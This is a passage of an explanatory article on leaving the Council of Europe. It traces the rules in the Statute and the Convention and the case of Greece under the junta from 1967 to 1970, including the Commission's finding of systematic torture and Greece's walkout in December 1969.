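# Greece's 1969 withdrawal and Russia's 2022 expulsion from the Council of Europe

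## How a state joins and leaves the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is an organisation of European governments, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ten states founded it in London on 5 May 1949: Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Its best-known achievements are the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a 1950 treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights (the Court), which rules on breaches of it. Two states have left the organisation over their conduct. Greece, then under a military junta, withdrew in December 1969 when it was about to lose its right to take part. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

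Both exits posed a dilemma. If the Council keeps a government that gravely breaks its membership conditions, it loses integrity because it tolerates conduct that those conditions forbid. But once that government is outside, the people living under it lose whatever protection the Convention gave them against its later acts.

The rules for joining and leaving are in the founding treaty (the Statute), which the Council of Europe (1949) publishes together with later resolutions on how the organisation works. The Convention is a separate treaty with its own exit rule, which follows a different timetable.

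### The organisation and its institutions

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though its name is easily confused with that of the European Council, the EU's meeting of heads of state or government. The EU has 27 member states, runs a single market and makes laws that bind its members directly. The Council of Europe has more members but much less power. The treaty-series edition of the Statute from the Council of Europe (1949), as amended in April 2022, lists 46 members, including Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, none of which belongs to the EU. The Council cannot make laws for its members. It usually produces further treaties, which, under a 1951 resolution, bind only the members that ratify them. Article 1 of the Statute also excludes national defence from its remit.

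The Statute sets up two main organs. The Committee of Ministers consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their alternates, and each state has one vote regardless of size. It admits, suspends and expels members, adopts the budget, and normally meets in private. The Parliamentary Assembly, called the Consultative Assembly in the Greek period, consists of members of the national parliaments and debates in public. Each country has between two and eighteen seats, depending mainly on its size. The Assembly can recommend action to the Committee of Ministers but cannot compel it to act. Under the 1951 resolution, the Committee is to consult the Assembly before inviting a state to join or asking a member to leave.

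The Court was instead created by the Convention, as was the European Commission of Human Rights (the Commission), which was unrelated to the EU's European Commission. The Commission examined complaints first until a reform abolished it in 1998. The original procedure matters for the Greek case and appears in full in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1953), the British government's printing of the treaty.

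Under that text, the Commission had one member for each state party, who sat as an individual and not as a government delegate. The Commission first checked whether it could take a complaint. Among other conditions, remedies in the national courts had to be exhausted, and the complaint had to be made within six months of the final national decision. A sub-commission of seven then established the facts with both sides and tried to secure a friendly settlement. If that failed, the Commission wrote a report giving its opinion on whether the state had breached the Convention. It sent the report to the Committee of Ministers and to the states concerned, which were not free to publish it.

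The Commission or one of the states involved then had three months to take the case to the Court, provided that the accused state accepted the Court's jurisdiction. If the case did not go to the Court, the Committee of Ministers decided whether there had been a violation, by a two-thirds majority of the members entitled to sit. It could set a deadline for the offending government to put matters right. If the government missed the deadline, the Committee had to publish the report and decide what further effect to give its decision. The Convention did not provide for fines or any other specific penalty.

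Two parts of this system were optional. A private person could complain to the Commission only about a state that had declared that it accepted such complaints, and the Court had compulsory jurisdiction over that state only if it had made a separate declaration. Governments could limit either declaration to a fixed term. The list of ratifications that Her Majesty's Stationery Office printed in October 1953 shows that Denmark had accepted both for two years, Sweden had accepted only individual complaints, and Greece had made neither declaration. The United Kingdom first accepted individual complaints in January 1966, for a term of three years.

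Inter-state cases, in which one or more governments complain about another, needed no declaration. People in a country that had not made the declarations therefore depended on foreign governments to bring a case for them, as Greeks did after the coup of 1967.

This changed on 1 November 1998, when an amending treaty, Protocol No. 11, came into force, abolishing the Commission and removing both options. The current text of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) lets any person, non-governmental organisation or group claiming to be a victim bring an individual application directly to the Court against any state that is party to the Convention, whether or not that state agrees. If the Court finds a violation and national law can repair the damage only in part, it can award just satisfaction, in practice money. Final judgments bind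 the state concerned, and the Committee of Ministers supervises whether the state carries them out. Russia's exit in 2022 took from people there a right that Greeks had never had against their own government when Greece withdrew in 1969.

A state can also face proceedings under both treaties at once, because Article 54 of the Convention (originally Article 61) preserves all the Committee of Ministers' powers under the Statute. The other members can therefore debate whether the state should stay in the organisation while it faces a legal case about particular violations, and neither proceeding has to wait for the other.

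### Joining: Articles 3 and 4

Article 3 of the Statute sets the conditions for membership. Every member must accept the rule of law and the principle that everyone within its jurisdiction should enjoy human rights and fundamental freedoms. It must also "collaborate sincerely and effectively" in pursuing the organisation's aim, which Article 1 describes as greater unity among the members for the sake of their common principles and their economic and social progress. A state must meet the Article 3 conditions to join, and seriously violating them is the ground for removal.

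Under Article 4, a candidate must be a European state that the Committee of Ministers considers able and willing to meet Article 3. After consulting the Assembly, the Committee votes on an invitation, which needs the support of two-thirds of all representatives entitled to sit on the Committee, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. With 46 members, that means 31 votes. The Committee also decides in advance how many Assembly seats the new member will have and how much it will pay. The state becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession with the Secretary General, the organisation's chief official.

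A state that joins the Council of Europe must ratify the Convention separately to become a party to it, and the organisation now expects every new member to do so. Only members may be party to the Convention, except for the European Union, which has been allowed to join it since 2010. A state that leaves the Council of Europe therefore cannot remain a party to the Convention.

### Leaving: Articles 7 and 8

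Under Article 7, a state can withdraw by notifying the Secretary General. It does not have to give reasons, and no one else has to vote on the decision. If the notice arrives in the first nine months of the financial year, which is the calendar year, the state leaves at the end of that year. If it arrives in the last three months, the state leaves at the end of the following year.

Article 8 is the route by which the other governments can act against a member. It has several steps, and at each of them the Committee of Ministers may act but does not have to:

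1. The member has "seriously violated" Article 3. The Committee of Ministers makes this judgment itself, and the Statute does not require a ruling by the Court beforehand.
2. The Committee of Ministers may suspend the member's rights of representation and request it to withdraw under Article 7.
3. If the member does not comply with the request, the Committee of Ministers may decide that it has ceased to be a member, from whatever date the Committee of Ministers chooses.

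The text sets no deadline for compliance in the third step, so it is unclear how long the Committee of Ministers must wait before treating silence as refusal.

The voting rules in Article 20 do not mention Article 8, so decisions under Article 8 fall into the residual category of "all other Resolutions". These need two-thirds of the votes cast, and the votes in favour must also be a majority of all representatives entitled to sit. If all 46 governments vote, 31 must be in favour. If ten stay away, 24 are enough, which is the minimum because it is the smallest majority of 46. Expelling a member can therefore take fewer votes than admitting one, which always takes 31. Nothing in the Statute stops the accused government from voting on its own suspension. However, the Committee of Ministers may decide, by the same residual majority, that a question is important enough to require unanimity, which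 would give any one government voting against it a veto.

Suspension, withdrawal and expulsion have different legal effects. A suspended state is still a member, but it loses its right to be represented, and so its seat and its vote. Article 8 removes nothing else, so the natural reading is that the state's duties continue in full, including its financial contribution and, if it is a party, its obligations under the Convention. People can still bring complaints against it. Withdrawal ends membership on the timetable set by Article 7, and the state keeps its seat until then unless the Committee of Ministers suspends it. Expulsion ends membership on a date that the other governments choose, which can be the day of the decision.

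Under Article 9, the Committee of Ministers may also suspend a member's representation for as long as its contribution remains unpaid. This power is unrelated to human rights, and Article 9 does not provide for expulsion. Since 1994, the governments have agreed to apply it, barring exceptional circumstances, once a state has failed to pay all or a substantial part of its contribution for two years.

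### How leaving ends the Convention

A state can also leave the Convention directly, by denouncing it. Article 58 (Article 65 before the 1998 renumbering) allows this once the state has been a party for five years, on six months' notice to the Secretary General. A government that decides to break the Convention therefore remains bound by it for six months after giving notice.

Under the Article's second paragraph, denunciation does not release the state from its obligations for anything it did before the denunciation took effect. Without this rule, a government facing complaints could escape them by leaving. The Court keeps what lawyers call residual jurisdiction over acts committed while the Convention still bound the state. Applicants may complain about those acts after the denunciation takes effect, as long as they meet the usual conditions, which today include a limit of four months after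 the final national decision.

Under the third paragraph, a state that stops being a member of the Council of Europe ceases to be a party to the Convention "under the same conditions". The English phrase could refer to everything before it, including the six months. The French text, which is equally authentic, has *sous la même réserve*, roughly "subject to the same reservation", and the singular fits better with the rule on past acts alone. If the six months apply, an expelled state remains bound for another half-year; otherwise it is free of the Convention at once, except for what it has already done. The paragraph also does not fix the day from which any six months would run. The Court had to settle the matter for Russia in 2022.

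Two hypothetical states illustrate how the rules combine. Both have been party to the Convention for decades, and each sends the Secretary General one letter announcing its withdrawal from the organisation and denouncing the Convention.

Arvenia sends its letter on 15 March 2030. Because this falls in the first nine months of the year, its membership ends on 31 December 2030, nine and a half months later. The Convention stops binding it in mid-September. Belmark sends its letter on 15 December 2030, so its membership lasts until 31 December 2031, more than a year later, while its obligations under the Convention end in mid-June 2031. The real Greek notice followed the same pattern as Belmark's. In a footnote to the Statute, the Council of Europe dates Greece's withdrawal to 31 December 1970, over a year after the walkout.

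If Arvenian police torture a prisoner in August 2030, he can bring an individual application, even after Arvenia has left if the national courts take that long to finish his case. If they torture another prisoner in October, the Court can do nothing for him, even though Arvenia is still a member of the Council of Europe and bound by Article 3 of the Statute. A judgment in the first prisoner's favour would bind Arvenia but may be hard to enforce, because once Arvenia has left, the Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, can no longer threaten it with the loss of its seat.

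Belmark's long notice period creates another problem, because Belmark would remain a voting member for a year after announcing its departure. The other governments could suspend it during that time. Whether they could also expel it is harder to say, because Article 8 provides for expulsion when a member ignores a request to withdraw, and Belmark is already withdrawing. Greece and Russia both gave notice while other members were taking action against them, a situation for which the Statute has no rule. The Committee of Ministers expelled Russia one day after receiving its notice, and the legal basis for the expulsion was disputed.

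## Greece under the junta and the case against it, 1967 to 1969

Greece joined the Council of Europe in 1949, a few months after its founding, and ratified the Convention in 1953. On 21 April 1967, about five weeks before a parliamentary election, right-wing army officers seized power in Athens. They cancelled the election, arrested more than six thousand opponents and ruled as a military dictatorship, known as the junta, until July 1974. For the first two and a half years, the other members had to decide what to do about a government that broke the conditions of membership but wanted to stay.

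### The claim of an emergency

The junta's first decree, Royal Decree No. 280, imposed martial law and suspended ten articles of the Greek constitution without setting a date for restoring them. The European Commission of Human Rights reproduced all ten in its January 1968 decision to take the case. Under those articles, police needed a judge's warrant to arrest anyone they had not caught in the act, and normally had to bring the prisoner before a magistrate within 24 hours. Nobody could spend more than three months in prison awaiting trial for a political offence. The articles also banned censorship and extraordinary courts, protected homes and private letters, and guaranteed freedom of assembly and association. They gave political defendants a jury and kept civilians out of courts martial unless they had endangered the security of the armed forces.

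On 3 May the Greek government notified the Secretary General that it was relying on Article 15 of the Convention. This article lets a state derogate from, or set aside, some of its obligations in a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may do so only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must keep the Secretary General informed of its measures and the reasons for them. Some protections stay in force even then, including the ban on torture in Article 3 of the Convention (which is unrelated to Article 3 of the Statute).

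In its letter of 3 May, the government mentioned only "internal dangers". It first gave its reasons on 19 September, five months after the coup and one day before the first states filed their complaints. It claimed that riots, daily strikes and a plot inside the army had brought Greece to the brink of anarchy since July 1965. It accused the Centre Union, the party of the former prime minister Georgios Papandreou, of forming a common front with the EDA, a left-wing party that it called a substitute for the banned Communist Party. It alleged that left-wing "shock brigades" had planned to storm public buildings in Salonica after a speech Papandreou was to give on 23 April, two days after the coup. The government also stated that nobody had been tortured in Greece since the army took over.

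### Why four outside governments brought the case

Only another government could take Greece to the Commission. The Assembly's Greek seats had been empty since the junta dissolved the parliament in Athens, and on 23 June 1967 its Standing Committee passed a resolution expressing the wish that governments refer Greece to the Commission. Denmark, Norway and Sweden filed identical applications on 20 September, and the Netherlands followed a week later. Buergenthal (1968), in *Proceedings against Greece under The European Convention of Human Rights*, describes these cases as a response to the resolution.

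Article 24 of the Convention allowed any party to refer "any alleged breach" by another, so the four governments did not have to show that Greece had harmed them or their citizens. Greece itself had brought the first inter-state case, in 1956, over British rule in Cyprus, where it had an obvious interest in the Greek-speaking majority. The Danish jurist Max Sørensen, who presided over the Commission, said that this was the first time states with no national interest at stake had started proceedings under the Convention.

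The four governments had no commercial reason to act either, and some reason not to. Buergenthal cites a newspaper report that the junta's prime minister, Constantine Kollias, had threatened on 2 September 1967 to break off trade with the Scandinavian countries. Public opinion at home favoured action. In May the Norwegian government had narrowly survived a censure motion over the delivery of a torpedo boat to Greece, and then promised to send no more military supplies.

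Other governments were more cautious. Belgium and Luxembourg associated themselves with the case without becoming parties to it. Britain declined to do even this, arguing that accusing Greece under the Convention would not help. The Dutch later stopped taking an active part, after Greek attempts at a boycott led exporters to press the applicant governments.

The junta first argued that the Commission had no power to judge a revolutionary government. The Commission rejected this argument on 24 January 1968. At that point the case concerned only rights that Article 15 allows a state to restrict in an emergency. On 27 January Amnesty International published a report by two lawyers who had travelled to Greece. The report listed 32 people who said they had been tortured. On 25 March the three Scandinavian governments added torture to their complaint, along with retroactive punishment, interference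 with property and the denial of free elections. Article 15 does not allow torture even in an emergency, so the junta now had to contest the facts.

The Greek government replied that the victims should have gone to the Greek courts first. The Commission heard arguments about this on 28, 29 and 31 May 1968. On 30 May, the junta dismissed thirty senior judges and prosecutors, including the president of the supreme court. The Commission accepted the new complaints the next day because it found that legal remedies in Greece were not effective.

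### The investigation

A sub-commission of the European Commission of Human Rights investigated the case. The Commission's report, *The Greek Case*, lists a hearing of the parties in September 1968, a week of witness testimony in November, a visit to Athens from 10 to 20 March 1969 and a further hearing in June. The Commission was a part-time body, and the case took up almost all of its time.

The junta would not let hostile witnesses leave the country, so the Scandinavian governments found Greek exiles to testify at the November hearings. Two of the junta's own witnesses then escaped from their delegation and asked the Norwegians for asylum, saying that they had been tortured and that their families were under threat. One testified, but the other went back to Athens without doing so and claimed that Jens Evensen, the head of the Norwegian delegation, had kidnapped him.

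The Convention obliged Greece to provide all the facilities needed for an inquiry on its territory. The government asked to postpone the visit, as it had sought delays at every earlier stage, and again got the delay. By the time the Sub-Commission arrived in March, wanted posters for Evensen had gone up in Greece. The Sub-Commission questioned witnesses with neither side present because it feared that Greek officials would intimidate them. It also inspected the headquarters of the Security Police in Bouboulinas Street, Athens. Philip O'Donoghue, a member of the Commission, later said that they could not have learned as much from any written description. *Lessons Learned* (2020), an article in the Austrian Law Journal, adds that some victims came face to face with the men they accused.

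The Greek authorities blocked access to Averoff Prison, to several witnesses with physical injuries, and to the island of Leros, where the junta held political prisoners in camps. The Sub-Commission broke off the visit. From then on it refused all requests for more time, and Greece stopped filing its papers. The inquiry heard 88 witnesses in all and filled more than 20,000 pages.

The Sub-Commission also had to seek a friendly settlement. The Scandinavian governments would not bargain over torture and wanted a deadline for free elections, while the junta offered Red Cross inspections. On 25 August 1969 the junta produced a timetable for restoring rights in stages by the end of 1970. *La position française au Conseil de l'Europe* (Catsiapis, 2007) publishes French diplomatic papers that include an assessment of the timetable by an official in Paris who wanted to help Athens. Even he thought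 parts of it were too obviously deceptive. He saw promise in the fourteen bills it listed, but noted that it did not state their contents and left the election law to the last stage. The timetable set no election date, and the talks failed.

### What the Commission found

The full Commission adopted its report of more than 1,200 pages on 5 November 1969. It had to decide the emergency claim first, because a valid derogation could have excused many of the other measures. By ten votes to five, it found that Greece had faced no emergency within the meaning of Article 15 on the day of the coup or afterwards.

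The majority put the burden of proof on the government and examined the three dangers the junta alleged. The first was a communist takeover. The inquiry found that the Greek communists had given up trying to seize power by force and lacked the means to do so. Although the government had access to every secret file in the country, it had produced only "very slender evidence". The speed with which the army crushed its opponents also suggested that they could not have organised a rising.

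The second alleged danger was a breakdown of constitutional government. The inquiry concluded that Papandreou and his son Andreas, also a leading politician, were committed to constitutional rule, and that the May election would probably have calmed the country. As for public disorder, the strikes and demonstrations had been no worse than in other European countries. Bombs went off after the coup, between September 1967 and March 1969, but ordinary police powers were enough to deal with them.

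The majority also faulted the government for not explaining itself until September, and held that a revolution does not release a state from its treaty obligations. Some of the five dissenters thought the coup had averted a real danger to the nation, and others thought a revolutionary government has more freedom to derogate.

Without a valid emergency, the Commission could apply the rest of the Convention in full. *The Greek Case* (Council of Europe, 1970), the ministers' later resolution on the report, lists the articles the Commission considered, and the table gives the Commission's conclusions.

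| Provision | Right | The Commission's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Violation: systematic torture of political prisoners |
| Article 5 | Liberty | Violation: detention by administrative order, without a court |
| Article 6 | Fair trial | Violation: martial law and arbitrary suspension of judges |
| Article 8 | Home and family life | Violation: unnecessary arrests at night |
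| Articles 9 and 10 | Conscience and expression | Violation: press censorship |
| Article 11 | Assembly and association | Violation: restrictions characteristic of a police state |
| Article 13 | Effective remedy | Violation: no independent courts, no inquiry into credible torture claims |
| Article 14 | Non-discrimination | Violation: unequal enjoyment of other rights, including expression |
| First Protocol, Article 3 | Free elections | Violation: indefinite suspension of elections |
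| Article 7 | No retroactive punishment | No violation: the junta had not enforced the disputed law |
| First Protocol, Article 1 | Property | No violation |

The section on torture runs to over 300 pages. The Commission examined thirty cases individually, applying the standard of proof it would have required of an individual applicant, and considered whether the prisoners had invented their stories to discredit the government. It found torture or ill-treatment proved beyond reasonable doubt in eleven cases. In seventeen others, Greek obstruction prevented it from finishing its investigation, but it found at least some indications of torture in each. The most common method was *falanga*, beating the soles of the feet. Others included electric shocks and mock executions. An annex lists 213 people allegedly tortured or otherwise ill-treated, five of whom reportedly died of their injuries.

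The Commission applied two tests, repetition and official tolerance, to decide whether the proven cases of torture amounted to a policy. The same methods recurred, and the authorities had received many substantiated complaints without investigating them or punishing anyone. The Commission therefore held that the Greek state practised torture systematically. No international human rights body had made that finding about a state before.

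The Commission's report ended with ten proposals, including the release of everyone held by administrative order, compensation for proven victims, and an end to the use of the basement cells in Bouboulinas Street in their existing condition. The tenth called for free elections "at the earliest date at which the necessary conditions can be established". The Commission set no election date, but it required the junta to restore political parties and public meetings promptly so that a vote could be free.

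### The Assembly's parallel action

The Assembly was meanwhile asking whether Greece still met the Statute's conditions of membership. According to CVCE's *Exclusion and withdrawal. The example of Greece*, a collection of documents on European integration, the Assembly resolved in January 1968 to recommend suspension or expulsion by the spring of 1969 unless Greece had restored an acceptable parliamentary democracy.

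The Assembly's rapporteur, the Dutch social democrat Max van der Stoel, visited Greece three times in 1968 before the junta barred him for alleged bias. He concluded that the regime undeniably failed the conditions in Article 3 of the Statute. Greece had no parliament, and neither the rule of law nor basic freedoms were secure. His report was public, unlike the Commission's, so the Assembly could debate it openly on 30 January 1969. The Assembly then adopted Recommendation 547. *Council of Europe Action on Possible Expulsion of Greece* (1969) gives the vote as 92 to 11, with 20 abstentions.

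In *Situation in Greece* (1969), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe declared that Greece was in serious violation of Article 3 and that the regime "ought to draw the necessary conclusions" and consider its position under Article 7, which covers withdrawal. The Assembly refused to recognise any Greek delegates until Greece had a freely elected parliament. It also recommended that the Committee of Ministers take appropriate action "within a specified period", having regard to Articles 3, 7 and 8, but left the choice of action and the length of the period to the ministers. The wording is more guarded than later accounts suggest, since they often describe the text as a call for expulsion, as *Lessons Learned* does. Lord Chalfont, a British Foreign Office minister, correctly told the House of Lords that the text "does not, of course, recommend the suspension of Greece", as recorded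 in *Greece and the Council of Europe* in Hansard, the British Parliament's official report.

The ministers considered the recommendation on 6 May 1969 and postponed their decision. They voted 13 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to draw the Greek government's attention to the Assembly's conclusions and to declare themselves ready to decide at their next meeting, due by December. The British Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, explained the next day that it could be right at first to keep a state in the organisation in the hope of influencing it, but "one cannot go on taking it indefinitely if no results occur" (Hansard, 1969).

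### The contest for votes

The Commission sent its report to the ministers on 18 November 1969. The report was confidential, but *The Sunday Times* and *Le Monde* both published parts of it before the end of the month. The junta accused the Commission of leaking it to influence the December meeting and declared the report "null and void". The Commission's secretariat denied responsibility. James Becket, one of the two lawyers behind the Amnesty report, said that well-informed sources traced the leak to Greeks resisting the regime. Newspaper readers across Europe now knew that an official inquiry had found systematic torture, and governments that wanted to keep Greece in the Council had to defend that position in public.

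France was the most active of them. Catsiapis prints the record of a conversation on 11 November in which the French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told the Greek ambassador that he had counted the votes and expected one or two to decide the result. He said West Germany would be decisive. He asked for concessions that would make Greece easier to defend, above all the removal of a clause that let the junta abandon its own timetable in case of *force majeure*. He said the Belgian and Dutch foreign ministers had told him that this clause was a main objection, and that both would vote against Greece as things stood, though with regret.

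The French government argued that suspension would strengthen the hardliners in Athens who most opposed reform. It also had a commercial motive. It had sold Greece four missile boats, and according to the internal note on the August timetable, France had an interest in helping the Greeks just after they had proposed to buy equipment. The prediction about hardliners was still worth considering, because Panagiotis Pipinelis, the Greek foreign minister, was using the case as leverage against them. He was a conservative monarchist who wanted the king back and elections in 1971. But after two and a half years in the organisation, the junta still had not offered an election date, and French officials themselves doubted its promises.

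The other main reason for hesitation was NATO, the Western military alliance, which relied on Greece to hold its south-eastern flank against the Soviet bloc. The United States did not belong to the Council of Europe but pressed its members to keep Greece in. Britain, which had long been ambiguous, was prepared to act against Greece in the Council, which existed to uphold parliamentary democracy and human rights, but opposed action in NATO. This let it satisfy critics of the junta at home without affecting the alliance. As late as 17 November, according to Hansard (1969), the minister George Thomson told the Commons that it would be premature to say how Britain would vote. By the second week of December the government had publicly backed suspension.

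The voting rule was also in dispute. A French circular of 29 November reports that the Council's legal service favoured the ordinary rule, which required two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least ten of the 18 members. France wanted to apply the stricter rule used for admitting new members, which required twelve votes. Greek diplomats raised the possibility of requiring unanimity, but their ambassador conceded that this was a maximal position.

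Eleven governments eventually sponsored the draft resolution to suspend Greece. Their votes would have been enough under the legal service's rule if no more than five governments voted against, but one short under the French rule. By the day of the meeting, only France, Turkey and Cyprus were still resisting suspension alongside Greece. Any one of the three other governments that had not sponsored the draft could have supplied the twelfth vote. *Lessons Learned* says that a two-thirds majority "appeared certain", and the declared positions support that judgement, although no vote was held.

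### The meeting of 12 December

The Italian foreign minister, Aldo Moro, chaired the ministers' meeting in Paris. The ministers had copies of the Commission's report but could not yet vote on it because the three-month waiting period had not ended. Most of what is known about the sequence of events comes from the statement that Thomson, Britain's representative, made to the Commons a few days later, recorded in Hansard's *Council of Europe Greece*.

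Nine governments circulated the draft suspension early in the meeting, and two more joined them. France, Turkey and Cyprus tried to postpone the vote but failed. Pipinelis spoke at length about the causes of the coup and the reforms his government planned, and argued that these qualified Greece to remain a member. Thomson said that Pipinelis had offered nothing new, and no firm date for elections or for lifting martial law. Several ministers then spoke in favour of suspension. Thomson told them that the Council "could no longer be true to itself" if a representative of the Greek regime continued to take part.

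According to *Greece*, a contemporary report in Time magazine, the ministers were about to leave for lunch at the Italian embassy, and suspension was almost certain to be the first business afterwards, when Pipinelis waved for the floor. He told Moro that he had something further to say, announced that Greece was leaving the Council of Europe, and walked out. Greece also denounced the Convention the same day.

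Pipinelis had earlier calculated that leaving would only increase the pressure on the junta. But after the leak, the British ambassador in Athens advised him that the junta would do better to withdraw voluntarily if it would not agree to a definite timetable for democracy. The historian Effie Pedaliu suggests that this change in Britain's position unsettled him. By leaving when he did, he spared his government a formal defeat.

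### What Resolution (69) 51 decided

The walkout made the draft suspension obsolete, and the ministers replaced it the same day with the Council of Europe's *Resolution (69) 51 on Greece* (1969). They adopted it unanimously, with Cyprus not taking part. France had planned to abstain on suspension but voted for the resolution. The text does not demand suspension, contrary to Catsiapis's description, and this probably made it easier for France to support.

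The resolution opens with the statement that Greece "has seriously violated Article 3 of the Statute". This meets the first condition in Article 8, but the ministers placed it in the preamble and attached no penalty to it. They cited as evidence the situation described in the Assembly's Recommendation 547 and did not mention the Commission's report.

They then noted that Greece had declared its withdrawal "as required in paragraph 7" of the recommendation. That phrase overstates what the Assembly had done and makes Greece's walkout look like compliance with a demand. In paragraph 7, the Assembly said that the regime ought to consider its position, and the Assembly had no power to require anything.

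Under the Statute's notice rules, Greece could in principle have kept its seat and vote for another year. The ministers therefore recorded their understanding that the Greek government would "abstain from any further participation" from that day. They concluded that, "on this understanding", they did not need to pursue suspension. This condition implies that they could have reopened the procedure if a Greek representative had returned to claim the seat. They ended by hoping that conditions in which Greece could "resume full membership" would soon return.

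### Whether Greece was in effect expelled

British politicians were arguing about Greece's withdrawal within days. In the House of Lords on 16 December, Lord Merrivale spoke of "forcing Greece's withdrawal", and Lord Chalfont, answering for the government, defended the policy without disputing the phrase (Hansard, 1969). The Council of Europe's short history, *Greece withdraws*, says instead that Greece "opted to leave".

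Several facts support Merrivale's description. The junta had tried for two years to stay in, and Pipinelis gave up only when he saw he was about to lose. Moro told the meeting that in practice Greece ceased to be a member at once. But the draft before the ministers would have suspended Greece, not expelled it, and they had never made the formal request to withdraw that must precede an expulsion. They had come close in May, when they passed on the Assembly's conclusions. *Lessons Learned* reports the term "de facto suspension", which is more accurate, since Greece stopped taking part in the organisation on 12 December but legally remained a member for another year.

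The distinction mattered most for people in Greece. If the ministers had suspended Greece, other governments could have kept bringing cases about new abuses as long as it remained a party to the Convention. The ministers were ready to accept that outcome. The junta instead chose to denounce the Convention, withdrawing from the only international procedure under which anyone had proved that its police tortured prisoners.

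## Greece outside the Council, 1970 to 1974

Greek representatives stopped attending the Council of Europe on 12 December 1969, but Greece legally remained a member until 31 December 1970. The European Convention on Human Rights ceased to bind Greece on 13 June 1970, six months after the junta denounced it.

The junta claimed that it had been free of both the Council and the European Convention on Human Rights since the day of the walkout. The European Commission of Human Rights' *Partial Decision of the Commission as to the Admissibility* (1970) quotes a January 1970 statement that most of the other governments regarded Greece as a member under de facto suspension. Those governments could therefore keep Greek diplomats out of their meetings and still apply the Convention to Greece, which they did twice in the spring of 1970.

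### The ministers' decision on the first case

The three-month waiting period on the Commission's report ended in February 1970. Nobody had taken the case to the Court, so the Committee of Ministers had to decide it. The ministers invited Greece to take part in their discussions, but the Greek government refused in a letter of 19 February, saying it had already rejected both the report and the Convention.

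In Resolution DH (70) 1 of 15 April 1970, the ministers of the Council of Europe adopted all the Commission's conclusions. This turned the Commission's expert opinion into a binding decision that Greece had violated ten articles, including the ban on torture.

Greece had made clear that it would not comply. The ministers set it no deadline for putting matters right and went straight to the last sanction available, publishing the report. They observed that they were acting in conditions "not precisely those envisaged in the Convention". They also urged the junta to end torture immediately and to release everyone held by administrative order, and resolved to follow developments in Greece.

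This gave Greek prisoners an official finding but no remedy. The ministers attached the Commission's ten proposals to their resolution, but they could not make the junta carry them out.

### The second Greek case

Denmark, Norway and Sweden had filed a new case five days earlier, on 10 April. A court martial in Athens was trying 34 people accused of belonging to Democratic Defence, an illegal opposition group. The court's president was an appeal judge whom the authorities had made a lieutenant-colonel for the trial, and four majors sat with him. The main defendant was a professor named Karageorgas. An explosion at his home in July 1969 had severely injured him, and according to the indictment he had been setting a time bomb.

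On 8 April the prosecutor asked for the death penalty for Karageorgas. The three governments filed their case two days later, and on 11 April the Commission's acting president asked Greece not to execute any of the 34 defendants while the case was pending. The next day the court sentenced Karageorgas to life imprisonment. It convicted 26 others, suspending seven of their sentences, and acquitted the remaining seven defendants. The court may already have decided on Karageorgas's sentence before the request, so the timing does not show that the request saved him.

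The Scandinavian governments alleged that officials had tortured at least twelve of the defendants and that the trial was unfair. The European Commission of Human Rights' *Decision of the Commission as to the Admissibility* (1970) summarises statements from nine of them, who described severe beatings, *falanga*, days without food or water, and threats of execution. Officials had used threats about one man's wife to force him to declare in public that he was well treated. The court martial refused to hear further evidence about torture, and its president threatened a defence lawyer who had raised the subject with prosecution.

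Greece replied on 17 April that the European Commission of Human Rights had no power to hear the case, because a state that leaves the Council of Europe ceases to be a party to the Convention and Greece had left on 12 December. The Commission rejected this argument on 26 May and held that it "is, and remains, competent" to deal with the complaints. Under the Statute's notice rules Greece was still a member, and its six months' notice of withdrawal from the Convention had not yet run out. In any event, Greece remained answerable for its acts before that notice expired, and the whole investigation and trial had taken place between July 1969 and April 1970.

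This was an early and clear statement of residual jurisdiction. It did not settle whether the six months also apply to an expelled state, because Greece was still a member of the Council when its obligations under the Convention ended.

On 16 July 1970, a month after the Convention stopped binding Greece, the Commission accepted the case for examination. The defendants did not have to exhaust remedies in the Greek courts, because the complaints concerned a practice of torture and the legislation that created the courts martial. Greece had not answered the Commission's last request for its views.

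The Council of Europe's *Overview of Inter-Cases before the ECHR* (2020) recounts that Greece refused to take part in the case and that the Commission declared itself unable to continue its work properly. The ministers took note of the Commission's report in 1971. Five years later, with democracy restored, Greece and the three Scandinavian governments jointly asked the Commission to close the case. The Scandinavian governments presumed that none of the defendants was still in prison. The Commission struck the case out on 4 October 1976 without deciding whether anyone had been tortured.

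The junta had less reason to cooperate than in the first case. In 1969 it had let investigators into Athens, and only partly obstructed them, because it wanted to keep its seat. By the summer of 1970 it no longer had a seat to protect. The Commission kept its legal power over past acts after the exit, but it could not compel a government to produce witnesses or open prisons.

### What Greece owed and what it kept

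The ministers settled the practical consequences of the withdrawal on 27 November 1970, five weeks before it took effect. The Council of Europe's *Resolution (70) 34 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970) required Greece to pay its full contribution for 1970, although it had been absent all year. In return, Greece would get back its share of the organisation's working capital and of any surplus for 1969 and 1970. Greece also remained responsible for its obligations under the Statute from before it left.

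Some Council of Europe treaties are open to non-member states, and others are reserved for members. After its withdrawal, Greece remained a party to every open treaty it had ratified. Under one of these, the European Cultural Convention, it could stay on the Council for Cultural Co-operation as long as it paid its share as a non-member. It could also remain in the Resettlement Fund, which dealt with refugees and overpopulation, and in joint arrangements for health checks on sea, air and land traffic.

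Greece lost only two of the treaties it had ratified, the Convention and the European Convention on Establishment, both of which were reserved for members. The Establishment treaty, which covers the treatment of one member's nationals in another member's territory, lapsed automatically on 31 December. Greece could also no longer ratify members-only treaties that it had already signed. The Secretariat treated those signatures as dormant, so they would regain their effect if Greece returned.

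The organisation thus cut Greece off from its political bodies but left much of the technical cooperation in place. As a result, the junta lost little by leaving, and a later government could return more easily.

### What protection Greeks lost

Greece had never accepted individual applications, so its withdrawal took that right from none of its inhabitants, who numbered about 8.8 million at the 1971 census. According to the Council of Europe's official table, *Declarations made pursuant to former Articles 25 and 46*, Greece first recognised the Court's jurisdiction on 30 January 1979 and first accepted individual complaints on 20 November 1985, eleven years after democracy returned.

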